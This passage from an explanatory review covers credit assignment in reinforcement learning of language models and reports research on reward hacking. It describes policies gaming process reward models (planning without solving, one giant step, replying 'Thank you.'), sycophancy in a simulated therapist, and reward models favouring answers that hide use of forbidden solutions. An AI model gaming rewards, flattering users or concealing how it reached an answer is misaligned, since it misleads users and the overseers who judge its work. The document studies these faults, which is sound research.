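| Answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Summing the rewards reinforces the plan, while taking their minimum discourages it. The minimum doesn't judge the plan more fairly, since the plan may have been sound, but it stops rewarding the policy for planning and then failing.

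In practice, the method multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T) and sums the results as usual. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the three credits above would be about −0.49, −0.49 and −0.01.

The rules also differ in how they treat padding:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, correct calculation, answer | 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
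| Three plans and no calculation | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Six plans and no calculation | 0.9 (six times) | 5.4 | 0.9 |

When a response's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding more plans doesn't raise the score. But a response made only of plans still scores higher than the correct solution, because the step scores themselves are still faulty.

The results followed the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on about 8,000 problems and averaged its accuracy over five tests:

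| Reward | Course of training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Step scores, minimum | Hacking at step 270 | 49.3% |
| Checked final answers only | Stable | 48.3% |
| Minimum, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | Stable | 53.3% |

The last three figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so the 49.3% leaves out the damage from later hacking. At step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step rewards kept rising. Adding checked answers prevented this with the minimum, but it did not prevent the early collapse with the sum. Nearly all of the gain from 49.3% to 53.3% came from one test, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, average accuracy with and without checked answers differed by less than a point.

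Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking with different causes. One policy planned without solving the problem because planning steps received high scores, and summing the step rewards made this worse. Another policy wrote its whole solution as one enormous step because that version of the credit rule subtracted an average reward from every step, which penalized solutions with more steps. In the third case, the policy answered with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The process reward model scored these responses highly because it judged each step without access to later ones, so it could not detect that no solution followed. Changing the credit rule delayed this hack, but Cheng and colleagues regard it as inevitable with this type of reward model unless training also uses another signal, such as whether the final answer is correct.

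So credit rules can create hacks as well as prevent them, even with the same reward model. However, taking the minimum step score changes the totals and can change which solution is best, as the second table shows. The experiment therefore compares two goals built from the same step scores. It doesn't show what would happen if developers divided one fixed total more finely.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found no significant difference in reward hacking on coding problems between rewarding the share of tests passed and rewarding only solutions that passed every test.

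### Changing the weights in paired responses

In *TD-DPO* (2026), Lai, Lai and colleagues tested finer credit on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or please a user at the expense of accuracy. Their models play a therapist talking with an autistic child. If the child says that excavators have wings, the therapist should not agree or praise the child, because that could reinforce the mistake. If the child changes the subject, the therapist should return to the question.

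The training pairs for TD-DPO were made by having GPT-4.1 lightly edit a fine-tuned model's responses, turning sycophantic replies into acceptable ones and vice versa. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, which left 912 for training. TD-DPO separates the text that the two responses in a pair share from the text that differs. In the rejected response only, it multiplies the terms for differing tokens by 2 and those for shared tokens by 0.5.

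The main measure was the share of 182 test replies that GPT-4.1 judged not sycophantic. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Not sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.24% |
| DPO | 86.81% |
| Shared tokens masked in both responses | 87.91% |
| TD-DPO's weights on the chosen response only | 80.77% |
| TD-DPO's weights on both responses | 90.11% |
| TD-DPO (weights on the rejected response only) | 92.31% |

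A human expert also found about 5 points less sycophancy with TD-DPO than with DPO, but the difference was under 2 points when a DeepSeek model was the judge. TD-DPO's replies were less repetitive and shorter, averaging 7.8 tokens, compared with 17.8 for DPO and 9.5 before preference training. Lai and colleagues attribute DPO's longer replies to a drop in the probability of the token that ends a response.

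Masking shared tokens instead of halving their weight lowered the score from 92.31% to 87.91%, a difference of 8 replies out of 182. This suggests that shared tokens contribute more than noise, and Lai and colleagues conclude that they keep the model close to its earlier way of speaking. But the masked version changed the weights in both responses, while TD-DPO changes only those in the rejected one. Applying TD-DPO's weights to both responses without masking lowered the score by 4 replies, so the masking itself may account for only about half of the drop.

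Downweighting words on only one side can also make words that both responses share more likely. Suppose both responses open with "Great question!" In plain DPO's first update, the pushes of +0.05 and −0.05 on each of those words cancel. TD-DPO halves the negative push, which leaves +0.025. TD-DPO is designed to reduce sycophancy, but it would therefore make praise more likely whenever both responses begin with it. If the shared opening is good, the same push could help preserve it, which fits the idea of an anchor.

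The study shows that better-placed weights can help a model learn from labels that correctly mark sycophancy as worse. It doesn't test what finer credit does when raters or a reward model favour flattery. If the labels favoured flattery, the extra weight would fall on the words that refuse to flatter.

### Repairing the credit or repairing the score

Dividing the same total reward more accurately among a response's tokens does not change how responses rank. Under the reward model that scores praise highly, the reply with the greeting still gets 6 points and the one without it gets 4. Finer credit only changes how quickly and reliably the policy learns to write the greeting.

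Repairing the score changes how the replies rank. If developers remove the bonus for praise, both replies score 4, and nothing in the score leads on-policy training to favour the greeting, even if every token gets equal credit. OpenAI made a similar repair when it removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins.

Repairing a reward model's scores is also difficult because the model can have several faults. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias shifts training pressure to the others. For example, a policy that no longer gains from praise might write longer answers if the reward model also overvalues length. Longer answers can also score higher for several reasons, some of them legitimate, so removing all of length's influence could penalize thorough answers along with padded ones.

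Finer credit and a better reward model therefore address different problems. Even a perfect reward model would not remove accidental credit, noise or faulty baselines like the one that led to single-step solutions. When the reward model is imperfect, finer credit may be more useful for finding its faults than for training despite them.

### Using attribution as an audit

In this kind of audit, the auditor first attributes a reward model's scores to parts or features of many responses, then looks for features that receive credit without an obvious reason, such as greetings. The auditor can also attribute scores to features inside the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks the reward model's internal state into features that people can interpret and computes the score from them.

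A language model can also suggest candidates. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) starts from two responses with different scores, along with a named attribute that might explain the difference. A language model then rewrites the lower-scoring response to improve that attribute, or the higher-scoring one to weaken it.

The auditor next edits the suspect feature and has the reward model score the new version. This step is necessary because a feature can receive a large credit and still have little effect when changed. In the sparse-autoencoder study, strengthening a feature associated with safety inside the reward model raised the scores of preferred answers to safety questions and left other scores largely unchanged.

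Rewriting text is harder to do cleanly. *BiasReducer* (2026) warns that rewrites can introduce systematic changes unrelated to the intended one. For features such as wordiness and emoji, it therefore subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite. For the greeting, an audit might produce these scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| "It is Canberra, not Sydney." | 4 |
| The same with a neutral opening, "Here is the answer." | 4.3 |
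| The same with "Great question!" | 6 |

Adding the greeting raises the score by 2 points, of which 0.3 comes from having any opening at all and 1.7 from the praise. An auditor would repeat the test on many prompts, since one reply could be unusual. They would also ask people to compare the same versions, because the scores alone can't show whether the praise deserves the extra points. If people don't value the praise, developers can correct the reward model and then repeat the audit for other features, in case the optimization pressure has shifted to one of them.

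Comparing versions of a response can also expose faults that dividing credit among its tokens would miss. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) gave a model mathematics questions along with a book of solutions and told it not to use the solutions. For each of 200 questions, the researchers had a language model write a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the book, and a right answer that didn't mention it. They scored all three with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and concluded that reward models can promote unfaithful reasoning. The fault in the third answer is a missing admission, which has no tokens to receive credit or blame, so an auditor has to add the admission and see whether the score falls.

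### An experiment that could separate the arguments

To find out whether finer credit reduces hacking, researchers would need to hold the reward model fixed and vary only the credit rule. Every policy would start from the same model and train on the same prompts with the same KL penalty. One group of policies might receive the whole score at the final token, another an equal share of the score at each token, and a third Shapley credits. A fourth could receive Shapley credits shuffled among the tokens, to test whether it matters which tokens get them.

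Human judges who had no part in training the reward model would then compare replies from several stages of each run, without knowing which rule produced them. The comparison should match policies by reward score as well as by training step. If finer credit mainly prevents accidents, judges should prefer the finer-credit policy's replies at the same reward score. If it mainly speeds up exploitation, quality at a given score should be similar, but the finer-credit policy's quality should start to fall after fewer training steps.

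The human vote that favoured DATC over GRPO comes closest to this design. But people judged only finished policies, so the vote doesn't show whether DATC would have started hacking sooner if training had continued.

Researchers could make the test more sensitive by adding 1.5 points to the score of any reply that contains a particular harmless phrase, and nothing for a second phrase that starts out equally common. Finer credit should keep the unrewarded phrase from spreading by chance and make the rewarded phrase spread sooner. Counting both phrases during training would measure these effects separately, and the human judgments would measure their combined effect.
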